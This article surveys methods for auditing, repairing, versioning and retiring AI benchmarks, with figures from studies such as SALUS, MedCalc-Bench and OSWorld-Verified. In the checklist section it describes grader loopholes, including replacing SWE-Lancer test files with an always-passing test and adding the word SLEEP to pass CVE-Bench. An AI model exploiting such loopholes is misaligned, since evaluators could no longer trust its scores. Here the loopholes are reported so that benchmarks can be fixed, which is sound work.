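BenchGuard's recall is even higher on ScienceAgentBench, where it found 11 of the 12 known defects, but its own audits had discovered those 12. The result therefore shows that the models can find the same defects again, and doesn't measure how many others remain.

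Wang and colleagues designed Auto Benchmark Audit to work on any benchmark with a checkable answer. One AI agent downloads the benchmark and lists where each task's instructions, tests, solution and environment are stored. A second agent opens those files with ordinary command-line tools and looks for faults. For each finding, it must name the supporting file, rate the severity and suggest a fix. In static mode, this agent sees only the task's files, while in trajectory mode it also reads records of AI models' earlier attempts and their test results.

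The static audit covered 34,285 tasks in 168 benchmarks and reported a serious fault in 25.7% of the tasks. The rate ranged from 13% in mathematics benchmarks to 42% in safety benchmarks. Human raters checked 56 of the serious findings, fully confirming 73% and judging another 18% partly right. Those 56 findings came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so the audit's precision may differ on the other 156.

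Better evidence comes from comparing the audit with independent repairs. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 had fixed a set of tasks without seeing the audit, and Wang and colleagues divided the substantive fixes into 21 faults. The trajectory audit had found 14 of them, and three more in part. It had also reported faults in tasks the maintainers had not changed. Wang and colleagues checked 11 of those findings by hand and fully confirmed eight.

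Records of earlier attempts seem to help. Raters fully confirmed 92% of 25 serious findings from a trajectory audit of SWE-bench Verified, though this is only loosely comparable with the 73% because the benchmarks differ. On the benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited in both modes, static audits reported about half as many serious problems as trajectory audits. A static audit that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence that a task is sound.

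### Weighing several models' verdicts

A majority vote counts every model equally, although a model may be good at simple queries and poor at complicated ones. SALUS is designed to learn when each model is reliable, without human labels.

The method begins with the four queries that the models write for each BIRD task. Each of 44 simple rules then labels the reference query as correct, incorrect or impossible to judge. Some rules compare the queries' results, and others compare their structure. The rest check the reference against the wording of the question, for example whether a question that begins "how many" leads to a count. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is from how often it agrees with the others, and gives each task a probability of being correct.

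SALUS next takes the 250 tasks that look most clearly correct and the 250 that look most clearly wrong, and treats those labels as true. It uses them to learn which kinds of query each of the four models judges well. The final verdict on each task gives more weight to the models that are reliable on similar queries.

On two BIRD tasks, for example, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the reference, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not. A vote would have to treat the two tasks alike. But the reference query uses three tables in one task and two in the other, and SALUS had learned to give GPT-4o's verdict more weight on the task with three. It correctly flagged that task and passed the other.

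On the 200 random tasks, SALUS caught 62 of the 68 faulty ones, with 15 false alarms. It found only two more faulty tasks than the majority vote but raised ten fewer false alarms. Part of this advantage may come from training on the tasks it checks. When the team excluded these 200 tasks from training, SALUS caught 60 of the faulty ones, with 18 false alarms. Running it on all 1,534 tasks costs about \$51.

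SALUS does worst at catching faults in the data. On a larger set of 298 checked tasks, it caught 127 of 134 wrong queries but only four of seven cases of inconsistent data. In one such case, two tables that should record the same posts contain different numbers of rows. All four models work with the same flawed database, so the flaw may not make their answers differ from the reference.

| Method | Who confirmed the faults | Precision | Recall | Cost per task |
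|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response statistics | Reviewers of flagged questions in nine benchmarks | 84% | – | – |
| Two models agree against the key | Reviewers of 87 pharmacology entries | 55% | 35% | – |
| BenchGuard, five models | Experts who had revised BixBench tasks | – | 83% | \$0.29 |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, trajectory mode | Maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2.0 | At least 58% | 67% | – |
| SALUS | Students and professors who checked 200 BIRD tasks | 81% | 91% | \$0.03 |

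The table is not a ranking, partly because precision depends on the share of tasks that are faulty. SALUS wrongly flags about 11% of sound tasks, but most of its flags in BIRD are right because a third of the tasks there are faulty. In a benchmark of 1,000 tasks with 50 faulty ones, it would catch about 46 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 108 sound tasks, so its precision would fall to 30%. Human review of each flag therefore matters more when a benchmark has fewer errors.

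### Sending experts to the doubtful items

Models can flag the items on which scarce experts should spend their time. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) did this for MedCalc-Bench, which tests whether models can compute medical risk scores from patients' notes. GPT-4 had helped to make the benchmark's reference answers by extracting the relevant facts from each note, which scripts then turned into a score. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, and one script counted part of a coma score twice.

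In the first of three phases, Ye and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro check each of the 1,047 test answers five times, along with the facts and formula behind it. They counted an answer as suspect if at least four runs found a clinically meaningful mistake, and 26.6% of the answers met that threshold. A physician reviewed seven of them and agreed with the model every time.

In the second phase, Gemini computed each score from the note and the question, without seeing the old answer. It could look up medical guidelines, run code and reply that the note did not contain enough information. Ye and colleagues accepted a new answer when four of five runs agreed or nearly agreed, which happened for 887 questions. For 286 of these, or 27.3% of the test set, the new answer differed materially from the old one or the model judged the score impossible to compute. That share is close to the first phase's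 figure, but the same model produced both, so any mistake it makes repeatedly could have affected both.

Physicians then worked out the answers to 50 of the questions with the largest disagreements, in most cases without seeing the original or new answer. The new answers matched the physicians' on 37 questions, and the original answers did so on 10. For whole-number scores under 20, a difference of one point counted as a match.

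On these disputed questions, Gemini's answers were clearly better than the originals, but 13 of the 50 still didn't match the physician's. The 74% match rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the selection concentrated on large disagreements. Only one physician answered each question, and that physician could be wrong. Ye and colleagues used the physicians' answers for these 50 questions. When a physician's answer showed that Gemini had misread a scoring rule, they also corrected other questions that used the rule.

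*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) estimated how much human work such a filter could save. Both datasets pair English sentences with translations into first-order logic, so that "every cat sleeps" becomes "for every *x*, if *x* is a cat, then *x* sleeps". Two reviewers trained in mathematics checked 275 entries from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS, without seeing output from the models the study later tested. They found wrong translations in 42.5% of the FOLIO entries and 42% of the MALLS entries. The FOLIO figure counts a whole story of about six sentences as wrong if the translation of any sentence is wrong. With the corrected translations, three models scored 11 to 23 percentage points higher.

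Brunello and colleagues then asked whether the reviewers could have used a model to decide which translations to check first. The model received a sentence, its translation and the meaning of each symbol. It had to accept the translation, reject it or mark it as uncertain, and supply a replacement if it didn't accept. Reviewers would check the uncertain cases first, then the rejected ones and finally the accepted ones.

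This order works if the model rarely rejects correct translations, since reviewers would otherwise waste time on them. Gemma 4, the best of the three models, rejected only about 3% of the correct FOLIO translations. Reviewers can safely skip the accepted translations only if the model also rarely accepts a wrong one. Gemma 4 accepted about half of all the translations, and more than 97% of those were correct.

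In a simulation with a reviewer who never makes mistakes, 90% of FOLIO was correct after the reviewer had checked 20% of it. Reaching the same level by checking the original entries in random order would have required checking 76%. For MALLS, the reviewer had to check 5%, compared with 76% in random order.

Much of this saving comes from repairs that nobody reviewed. Only 57.5% of the FOLIO translations were initially right, so a reviewer who corrects 20% of the entries can raise accuracy to 77.5% at most. The other 12.5 points needed to reach 90% must come from the model's own replacements. In MALLS, a reviewer who corrects 5% of the entries can raise accuracy from 58% to 63%, and the model's replacements supply the remaining 27 points. As a control, Brunello and colleagues ran the procedure on 213 logic exercises with verified answers, and it made up to 5% of the entries worse. They advise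 measuring the model's error rates on a small checked sample before using the method on new data.

### From a flag to a repair

A model can be right that an item is faulty and still propose a bad correction. SALUS suggests a replacement query when at least three of its four models obtain the same result. In its larger test, it detected 127 of the 134 wrong queries (95%) and proposed replacements for 75. When run on the database, 59 of these replacements gave the same result as the correction people had written. SALUS therefore repaired 44% of the wrong queries correctly, and about one in five of its proposals was wrong. These repair figures cover only faulty tasks. SALUS also flagged 15 of the 132 sound tasks in the set, where any change to the result would make a right answer wrong.

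Rewriting a question is even riskier, because the new version may be well written but test something else. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* describes a pilot study in which GPT-4o revised 20 macroeconomics questions. Experts judged 17 of the revised questions free of writing flaws, but only 14 still covered the intended content.

Revisions can also introduce new flaws. *BenchMarker* (2026) presents a toolkit that uses language models to find badly written multiple-choice questions. According to the same review, its developers told three models which flaws to fix in questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The revisions reduced the share of questions with at least two flaws from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the toolkit found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the revised questions.

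BenchMarker itself identified those new flaws, and no expert confirmed them. On benchmark questions, its best model agreed only moderately with human annotators (kappa of 0.53), so some of the new flaws may be false alarms. Others may have been in the original questions, where the toolkit missed them. The result is a good reason to check revised questions again, but it doesn't measure how often models damage them.

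### When models share a mistake

Most of these methods treat agreement among models as evidence. The *SALUS* paper illustrates why this might work. If each of four models is wrong on 35% of tasks, and their mistakes are independent, all four will be wrong on the same task only about 1.5% of the time. But models train on much of the same text and may misread a question in the same way. In the random BIRD sample, most of the four models disagreed with the reference on 25 (19%) of the 132 tasks that people had judged sound. The models may have made different mistakes on those tasks, but the vote still went against a correct answer.

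Running one model several times helps even less. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that their five runs use the same model and prompt, so the vote would not correct a consistent misreading of a scoring rule. The reliability estimates in SALUS have a related weakness. Rules get higher estimates when they agree with one another, so if most rules share a mistake, they appear accurate.

The danger is greatest when auditors replace answers automatically. Suppose a benchmark of 1,000 questions has 40 wrong reference answers, and the models agree on the right answer to 30 of these questions but also agree on the same wrong answer to 30 of the 960 questions whose reference answers are correct. Automatic replacement would correct 30 reference answers and make 30 correct ones wrong, so the benchmark would still have 40 errors. All 60 changes would raise the models' scores. A later audit that looks for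 disagreement between the models and the answer key would not flag the 30 new errors, because the models would now match the key.

A model that audits a benchmark can also bias it towards models like itself. If the model flags questions because it can't solve them, and maintainers remove those questions, the benchmark loses some of its hardest valid questions. In the MedCalc-Bench study, four newer models scored 16 to 23 points higher on the revised answers than on the originals. Gemini had produced most of the revised answers, so some of the gain may come from mistakes that those models share with Gemini. The physicians' results make it unlikely that shared mistakes explain most of the gain, but they cover only 50 questions.

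Blind human review is the most direct safeguard. The MedCalc-Bench physicians computed the answer themselves, so they did not need to judge whether Gemini's reasoning sounded convincing. Reviewers who know which version is new may favour it. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* describes a study in which four of the researchers preferred questions revised with ChatGPT, while ten outside reviewers found no significant difference overall. The researchers had also practised applying the criteria together, so their preference may not be due only to knowing the study's purpose.

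If experts blindly review only the questions where the models disagree with the answer key, they will miss mistakes that the models share with the key, so they also need to check a random sample of the questions where the models and the key agree.

When people can check a suspected error by running code or looking something up, they don't have to rely on agreement among models. Anyone can open the ScienceAgentBench files and see that the names differ, or start a container and find that a program is missing. But running code often shows only that two answers differ. SQLDriller, an earlier auditing tool tested in *SALUS*, builds small databases on which two queries give different results, then has to use a language model to judge which result fits the question. It caught 61% of the faulty tasks in the larger BIRD set, and 68% of its flags were correct. Errors in medical questions or safety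 rubrics may not be testable by running code at all.

Using models from several developers as auditors helps mainly because they miss different faults. In the BixBench audit, five models together found seven more faults than the best one alone. Even when the models agree, they can be wrong, because models from different companies can learn the same misconception. Maintainers could test whether auditors favour their own company's models by repairing the benchmark separately with each company's model and comparing the resulting rankings. If every company's models did best on the version repaired by their own company's auditor, the choice of auditor would be affecting the rankings.

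### Bugs in the audit

Bugs in an audit's own software can produce false findings. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) recorded the bugs in one of their own audits. It changed the wording, format or meaning of questions from five safety benchmarks and measured how much the scores of two small models changed, whereas the audits above looked for wrong answers. Ideally, scores should change little when only the wording changes, and a lot when a change in meaning reverses the right answer.

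Li and colleagues describe five ways such an audit can go wrong. One is that a change never reaches the model. For two benchmarks, the program saved a new format for the answer labels where the grader didn't read it, so the models always saw the original question. Another is that the program fails to read the response. On one benchmark, it could extract an answer from only 44% of a model's responses and counted the rest as wrong.

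The grader may not follow the benchmark's own rules. Each CrowS-Pairs item contains two sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and the program treated the stereotyped one as correct. One model's score of 99% looked like near-perfect fairness but meant that it almost always preferred the stereotype. The margin of error may also be unreliable if its calculation ignores that each changed question has a matching original. Finally, the auditor may misread a correct number. In the bias benchmark BBQ, swapping one social group for another should not change a fair model's answer, so zero change can be a good sign there, though it can be a bad sign elsewhere.

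One bug would have produced a particularly convincing false finding about ToxiGen, a benchmark in which models judge whether statements are toxic. The program compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two possible answers, but it looked only at the 50 most likely next words or word fragments. On most questions neither answer was among them, so the program treated both as impossible and chose the more common label by default. Changes to wording and format therefore had no effect on the score. Changes of meaning affected it only because they altered the correct label while the program's choice stayed the same. The audit would have reported that ToxiGen scores depend on meaning and not on wording, as they should in a good benchmark, even though the models' judgements had barely affected the scores.

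Li and colleagues had introduced this bug while fixing another, and noticed it only when they looked at the probabilities behind individual results. Their study covers a single project, so it can't show how common such bugs are. Audits of reference answers run similar risks. For example, if a program can't read a model's correct response, it may record a disagreement and flag a sound item.

They recommend that auditors publish a log of every bug they find, including the false result it produced, the correction and how much the figures changed. They also ask for a test that fails on the old code, so that the next repair can't reintroduce the bug unnoticed.

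## How benchmark maintenance is and could be organised

A benchmark can become faulty even if nobody made a mistake in building it. OSWorld is a set of tasks that AI agents carry out on a virtual computer, some of them on live websites. Its graders often check what an agent did by looking for a particular element in a page's code. In *AI Agent Benchmarks are Broken*, ddkang describes a website that removed the element `search-date`. The grader still looked for that element, so it marked correct actions wrong.

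Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that website changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's Chrome section. They report that this lowered the score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent on OSWorld, by 28 percentage points in that section. But 13 tasks are 28% of 46, so the loss could be that large only if UI-TARS would otherwise have solved all 13. UI-TARS scored 40% on the whole benchmark after repairs, according to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), so 28 points is better read as an upper limit.

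XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, also found that some websites had begun to block automated visitors and that speedtest.net had removed an export function that one task needed. In July 2025 the lab reissued the benchmark as OSWorld-Verified, after some ten people had spent about two months dealing with about 300 reported problems. If they worked full-time, that is roughly 3,200 hours, or eight times the 400 hours the lab had spent checking tasks before the first release. Many of the problems were ambiguous instructions or graders that rejected valid solutions, rather than results of outside changes. A notice posted on the *OSWorld* page on the day of the reissue lists eight Google Drive tasks that may still fail during setup because of network changes.

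Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a benchmark's environment at release, for example by storing copies of the websites. The tasks then stay the same, but agents no longer face the live web. If a benchmark has to use live sources, automatic checks can show when a source stops working. *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) describes a dataset creator who wrote scripts for this. The paper also suggests holding back some of the collected data to replace items that disappear. The replacements need to resemble the lost items, or the benchmark will gradually become a different test.

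### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist for benchmarks in which an AI agent acts over many steps. They drew on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of faults and their own experience.

The first part covers task validity, which means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark's developers want to measure. Developers should, for example, clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and detect when an outside service is down. If possible, they should also write a program that solves each task, to show that it can be done.

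The second part covers outcome validity, which means that a response passes if and only if the agent has completed the task. Its items depend on the type of grader. A string match should accept equivalent answers and should not reward an agent for listing every possible answer. Software tests should cover the relevant parts of the code, and an AI grader should have evidence that it is accurate. The third part has 13 items on reporting, such as publishing the data and estimating how much known faults affect the scores.

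Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. For these requests, the grader checks only that the database has not changed, so an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o does. In the coding benchmark SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% by replacing the test files with a test that always passes.

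They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, in which agents attack vulnerable web applications. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause with the command SLEEP and infers hidden data from the delay. The original grader only checked whether the word SLEEP appeared in the database's log, so an agent could pass by adding the word to a query without making the database pause. This flaw had inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points.

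A benchmark can do well on the checklist and still have many errors. On UIUC Kang Lab's *agentic benchmarks* website, the checklist team gives SWE-bench Verified 100% for task validity and 50% for outcome validity. OpenAI's engineers later judged at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks faulty. The checklist can record that developers had people review the tasks, but not how many errors the reviewers missed. A benchmark can also meet a checklist item at release and fail it a year later, so maintainers need to repeat the checks that depend on outside services.

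### Versions, error reports and appeals

Scores on a repaired benchmark are easier to interpret if its maintainers publish what they changed and when. Epoch AI released the corrected FrontierMath as version 2, with a dated changelog giving the number of problems corrected and removed, and kept version 1 available. In May 2026, the Terminal-Bench team released version 2.1, which fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. The team discussed each fix in public and ran a selection of agents on both versions.

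XLANG Lab calls OSWorld-Verified an "in-place upgrade" of OSWorld. The lab published a log of its fixes, reran models and asked users to compare their results only with the new results. But the revised tasks replaced the old ones at the same web address, so researchers who download "OSWorld" at different times can get different tasks. Epoch AI lists changes to the data among the reasons differences in OSWorld scores are hard to interpret.

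*Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that the websites hosting datasets assign a new version number whenever a data file changes, so maintainers wouldn't have to remember to do it. The websites could also require a named contact for each dataset.

Maintainers also need to hear about errors. XLANG Lab says most people who find a fault in OSWorld have no reason to report it. Some correct their own copy instead, and some change tasks to get higher scores. Terminal-Bench has had more success, since many of the fixes in version 2.1 began as user reports. But users probably examine their own model's failures most closely, so fixing only what they report will bias scores upward, as any check limited to failed items does.

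A bounty gives people a reason to report errors, and FrontierMath's creators said in 2024 that they would expand theirs. But outsiders can check only the problems they can see, and Epoch AI has published 12 of FrontierMath's 338. The number of reports also depends on how hard people look, so few reports are weak evidence that a benchmark has few errors.

If a task has a formal specification, a proof can settle an appeal. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, present a benchmark of 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications written in Lean, each of which states precisely how the code must behave. Agents have to prove that the code meets every specification, and in one mode they also write the code. An agent that finds a fault in the benchmark can submit a proof of any of the following instead:

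- The reference code violates at least one specification.
- No possible code satisfies a particular specification.
- Code can satisfy each specification in a group separately, but no code satisfies all of them.

Suppose one specification requires a function to return 0 for an empty list and another requires it to return 1. No program can satisfy both, and an agent can prove this. A person then reviews the item and corrects it. While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues found several errors this way that manual review had missed.

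Because Lean checks the proof, it doesn't matter who submits it or whose model would gain. But if some code can satisfy a specification, the method can't detect that the specification is too weak or describes the wrong behaviour. It therefore helps mainly with false rejections. Most benchmarks have no formal specifications, so people have to judge the appeals.

### How well benchmarks are maintained

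Reuel, Hardy and colleagues (2024), in *BetterBench*, scored 24 benchmarks against 46 recommended practices, giving each practice 0, 5, 10 or 15 points. Maintenance averaged 9.6, just below the 10 points they consider reasonably good. Only implementation, which includes providing code to reproduce the published results, averaged less, at 6.2. MMLU had the lowest score for usability, which combines implementation, documentation and maintenance.

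The maintenance score covers only whether maintainers have checked within the past year that the code still works, offer a feedback channel and name a contact person. A benchmark could get full marks even if its maintainers never answered a report or corrected an answer, so the score probably overstates how well maintainers deal with errors. Reuel and colleagues also describe how to retire a benchmark, but they did not score benchmarks on retirement because most were still in use.

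The BetterBench team also promised to keep its own assessments up to date. Its website calls the list of scores a "living database" and invites users to suggest more benchmarks. In September 2026, however, the home page still gave the number of benchmarks as 24 and invited readers to a conference held in December 2024. The team may have updated individual scores without changing the home page, but there is no sign that it regularly adds benchmarks.

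### Who does the work

A benchmark's creators know what each item should test, and they can see the private items. But they may overlook the same faults again, and they have their reputation to protect. Their funding may also end long before people stop using the benchmark. XLANG Lab advises future creators to budget much more time and staff for maintenance.

Outside auditors have no stake in the original design. One outside team, for example, estimated how many errors remained in BIRD after its maintainers updated it. However, outsiders usually do a single audit and can't change the official version.

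Model developers have the most money and can see thousands of their models' attempts. Z.AI, which makes the GLM models, contributed to 11 of the 28 fixes in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Moonshot AI, OpenAI, ByteDance, Anthropic and Simular gave feedback on OSWorld or helped to fix it. All these companies build models or agents that people test on such benchmarks. Even if every report is correct, a company that reports only its own model's correct answers that were marked wrong will gain more than one that reports nothing. Maintainers can reduce this bias by regrading every model after each fix and checking a random sample of items that nobody reported.

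A standing body could maintain many benchmarks and keep working after their creators have moved on. The hosting websites described in *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* could keep the records, but subject experts would still have to find the wrong answers, such as chemists for chemistry questions. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that government agencies, industry groups or public-interest organisations publish lists of benchmarks that people should stop using. It suggests, for example, that the European Union's AI Office could do this for benchmarks of dangerous abilities. Developers could appeal through a process with a named contact, a timetable and a board of independent experts.

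| Who maintains it | Knowledge | Independence | Money | Access to private items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creators | Know the purpose of each item | Have a reputation to protect | Often ends after publication | Full |
| Outside auditors | Depends on the experts they recruit | High, unless they sell a rival product | Usually for one audit | Only by agreement |
| Model developers | Have many model attempts to study | Low, since scores affect their sales | Plentiful | Would weaken the test |
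| Standing body | Would need to hire experts in each subject | Depends on who funds it | Would need permanent funding | Possible under contract |

No single group does well on every criterion, so it is better to divide the work. A benchmark's creators could make the repairs, and model developers could submit evidence of faults. An outside team could then check a random sample of items, including private ones, and publish the error rate. This team should not depend on the creators or any one model developer for funding.

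### Four maintenance policies

#### Repair in place

Repairing a benchmark keeps the sound items and often costs less than building a new one. It also keeps new scores partly comparable with old ones, which is why XLANG Lab changed graders rather than tasks wherever it could. But repair does not address contamination, and it may leave many errors, as the November 2025 update of BIRD did.

Correcting individual items or their graders can't fix a flaw in a benchmark's overall design either. OSWorld is supposed to measure how well agents use a graphical interface. According to Epoch AI, about 15% of its tasks can be done with terminal commands alone, and in another 30%, terminal commands and Python scripts can replace much of the intended use of the interface.

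#### Purpose-built replacement

A new benchmark can correct design flaws in the old one and incorporate other lessons from it. XLANG Lab has developed OSWorld 2.0, with support from Snorkel AI through a grant programme for open benchmarks. But a replacement starts with no past scores, and its own errors may be found only later, as happened with SWE-bench Pro.

#### Regular renewal

Maintainers can replace the questions in some benchmarks on a schedule. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) uses questions from the 2026 editions of six Japanese exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. An AI coding agent wrote programs to convert the exam papers into 321 items. One of the researchers then compared every item with the original page, which took about 12 hours. The team can repeat the process when new editions come out.

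Renewal limits contamination because new questions appear after a model's training data was collected. It also keeps the answers current, which matters in tax, where a change in the law can make a correct answer wrong. Neither benefit is guaranteed. Sugiura and colleagues point out that most developers don't publish when their training data ends, and that models may be trained further later.

The checking took only 12 hours because the reviewer just had to compare each item with its source. This finds copying mistakes but not errors in the published answer keys. Renewal also works only where someone else keeps writing good questions. A new edition may be easier or harder than the last, so scores from different editions are not directly comparable.

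#### Private test sets

Keeping a benchmark's items private makes models much less likely to have trained on them and stops developers from tuning their models to them, but it also means fewer people can find errors. Almost all of FrontierMath's problems were private, which may be one reason so many errors remained until 2026. Privacy can't be the only reason, since SWE-bench Verified and BIRD were public and also had many errors.

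Outsiders can't learn much about the rest of a benchmark from a few published samples. If they checked FrontierMath's 12 public problems and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 22%, even assuming the 12 were chosen at random. An outside auditor with confidential access can learn far more. Access also has to be fair, and OpenAI's access to part of FrontierMath is exclusive, so readers have to trust that this doesn't help its models.

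Maintainers can also combine these policies. FrontierMath's maintainers repair a mostly private benchmark, and a team that renews its questions every year could keep the newest edition private until the next one is ready.

### Keeping scores comparable

Each correction that affects scores creates a new version of the benchmark. If maintainers correct errors every week, models tested a month apart will have been tested on different versions, but if they wait a year, everyone keeps using answers known to be wrong. HLE-Rolling, the continually revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, faces this trade-off. As a compromise, maintainers could publish a list of known errors immediately but change the official version only a few times a year. Anyone who needs a more accurate score in the meantime can leave out the listed items.

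The most reliable way to compare old and new models is to run them all on the new version. This can be cheap for a benchmark of short questions. Running 12 models on JFinBench three times each at maximum effort costs about \$1,400, excluding grading, based on the costs that Sugiura and colleagues report. Agent tasks that take hours cost much more. Maintainers may also lose interest in old models or lose access to them. The team behind Android Bench, a Google benchmark, updated it on 8 July 2026 and archived six models the same day, according to Android Developers' *Changelog*. If nobody runs the archived models again, they will have scores only on the earlier version.

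When old models are no longer available, researchers can compare scores on the items that did not change. Suppose maintainers repair 100 of a benchmark's 500 items. If model A scored 60% on the old version and model B scores 68% on the new one, researchers can compare the two models on the 400 unchanged items.

| | Model A, old version | Model B, new version |
|---|---|---|
| 400 unchanged items | 264 correct (66%) | 268 correct (67%) |
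| 100 repaired items | 36 correct | 72 correct |
| All 500 items | 300 correct (60%) | 340 correct (68%) |

The one-point gap on the common items is too small to show that B is better. Most of the eight-point difference comes from items on which A was never tested fairly. B may still be better at the kind of question that needed repair, but only running A on the new version could show that.

Exam boards use common questions in a similar way to compare candidates who took different papers. The method requires maintainers to publish which items changed and to keep each model's result for every item, not just its overall percentage. The common items are the oldest in the benchmark, so newer models are more likely to have seen them in training. Keeping some of them private reduces this advantage.

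### When to retire a benchmark

San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons for retiring a benchmark:

- Leading models score close to the maximum.
- Models have memorised the items.
- Some types of answer are much more common than others, so a model can score well without the intended ability.
- Too many labels are wrong.
- The task no longer matters.
- The benchmark rests on an assumption that no longer holds.
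- The meaning of the task or its labels has changed over time.

They deliberately set no thresholds. They also distinguish full retirement from partial retirement, in which maintainers correct or remove the faulty parts. A benchmark with some wrong labels may need only partial retirement, while one that tests an obsolete task should usually be retired in full.

Errors and saturation are easier to judge together, because wrong reference answers can hide how close the leading models are to the maximum score. If 3% of a benchmark's reference answers are wrong and no model matches them, leading models that score 95% to 97% could score 98% to 100% after a repair. The benchmark could then no longer show which of them is best.

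Epoch AI declared FrontierMath's Tier 4 saturated about three months after releasing the corrected version on 12 June 2026. In September, QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 private problems.

The repair was still worthwhile because it allowed a more accurate estimate of what both earlier and current models could do. But once models can solve nearly all the sound items, a team with little expert time might reasonably work on a successor benchmark instead.

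A benchmark that no longer distinguishes between the best models may still distinguish between others. On JFinBench, Claude Fable 5 scores 96% and GPT-6 Astra 94%, but the best open-weight model scores 83%. Maintainers could therefore retire JFinBench for comparing the leading models and keep it for the rest. San Joaquin and colleagues likewise recommend separate lists for different uses.

Retirement also needs a procedure, because people often go on using retired datasets. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) summarises one that Luccioni and colleagues proposed in 2022. Maintainers would publish their reasons, a timetable and a plan to limit any harm from the removal, and users could appeal. Researchers could still get access afterwards for purposes such as historical or legal work. Anyone writing a new paper would have to confirm that they hadn't used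 a retired version.

Only publishers and conference organisers can enforce that last step, and few others have a strong reason to act. San Joaquin and colleagues note that AI companies gain little by abandoning a benchmark on which their models do well, and that benchmark creators may want to protect their earlier work. A company may also be too eager to retire a benchmark on which it does badly. Maintainers could avoid some disputes by announcing their retirement criteria when they release the benchmark, before anyone knows which models will do well.

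### An audit plan for 500 items

The following plan is an illustration with invented results. It applies to a 500-item benchmark on which a leading model passes 420 items, or 84%. Several strong models from different companies all fail the same 60 items.

| Check | Number | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all items | 100 items | 9 faulty |
| Every item that all the strong models fail | 60 items, 12 of them already in the random sample | 24 faulty |
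| The leading model's passes in the random sample | 84 responses | 3 wrong |

Two experts independently check each item. They first work out the answer without seeing the reference answer or any model's response, then compare their answer with the reference answer and examine the grader. A third expert settles disagreements. Nobody tells the experts which items the models failed.

The random sample gives an error rate of 9%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5% to 16%. The second check makes this estimate slightly more precise. All 60 items that the models failed have now been reviewed, and 24 are faulty. The random sample also included 88 of the other 440 items, and four of those were faulty. At that rate, the 440 contain about 20 faulty items, which brings the estimated total to about 44 of the 500 items, or 8.8%, with an interval of about 6% to 15%.

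For the third check, the reviewers look at the leading model's responses to the sampled items, but only after recording their verdicts on the items. Three of the 84 passes in the sample are false acceptances. At that rate, about 15 of the model's 420 passes are wrong, so about three points of its 84% score come from wrong answers. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from one to eight points. To compare this model with a rival, the reviewers also need to check the rival's passes on the same items.

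The team has now found 28 faulty items, so about 16 probably remain among the 352 that nobody has checked. This assumes the reviewers notice every fault. If they catch only 80%, the benchmark started with about 55 faulty items and about 27 remain. The repairs may also be wrong, so another expert should try to refute each one, as in SciCode-Verified. The team can then release a numbered version, with a list of the changes, and run the current models on it.

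If each expert needs an hour per item, the first two checks take 296 hours, or about 11 hours for each faulty item found. Checking the remaining 352 items would take another 704 hours and find about 16 more, at 44 hours each. The extra checking may be worthwhile for a benchmark that people will use for years. If the leading models are already close to the maximum score, the team might better spend those hours on a replacement.
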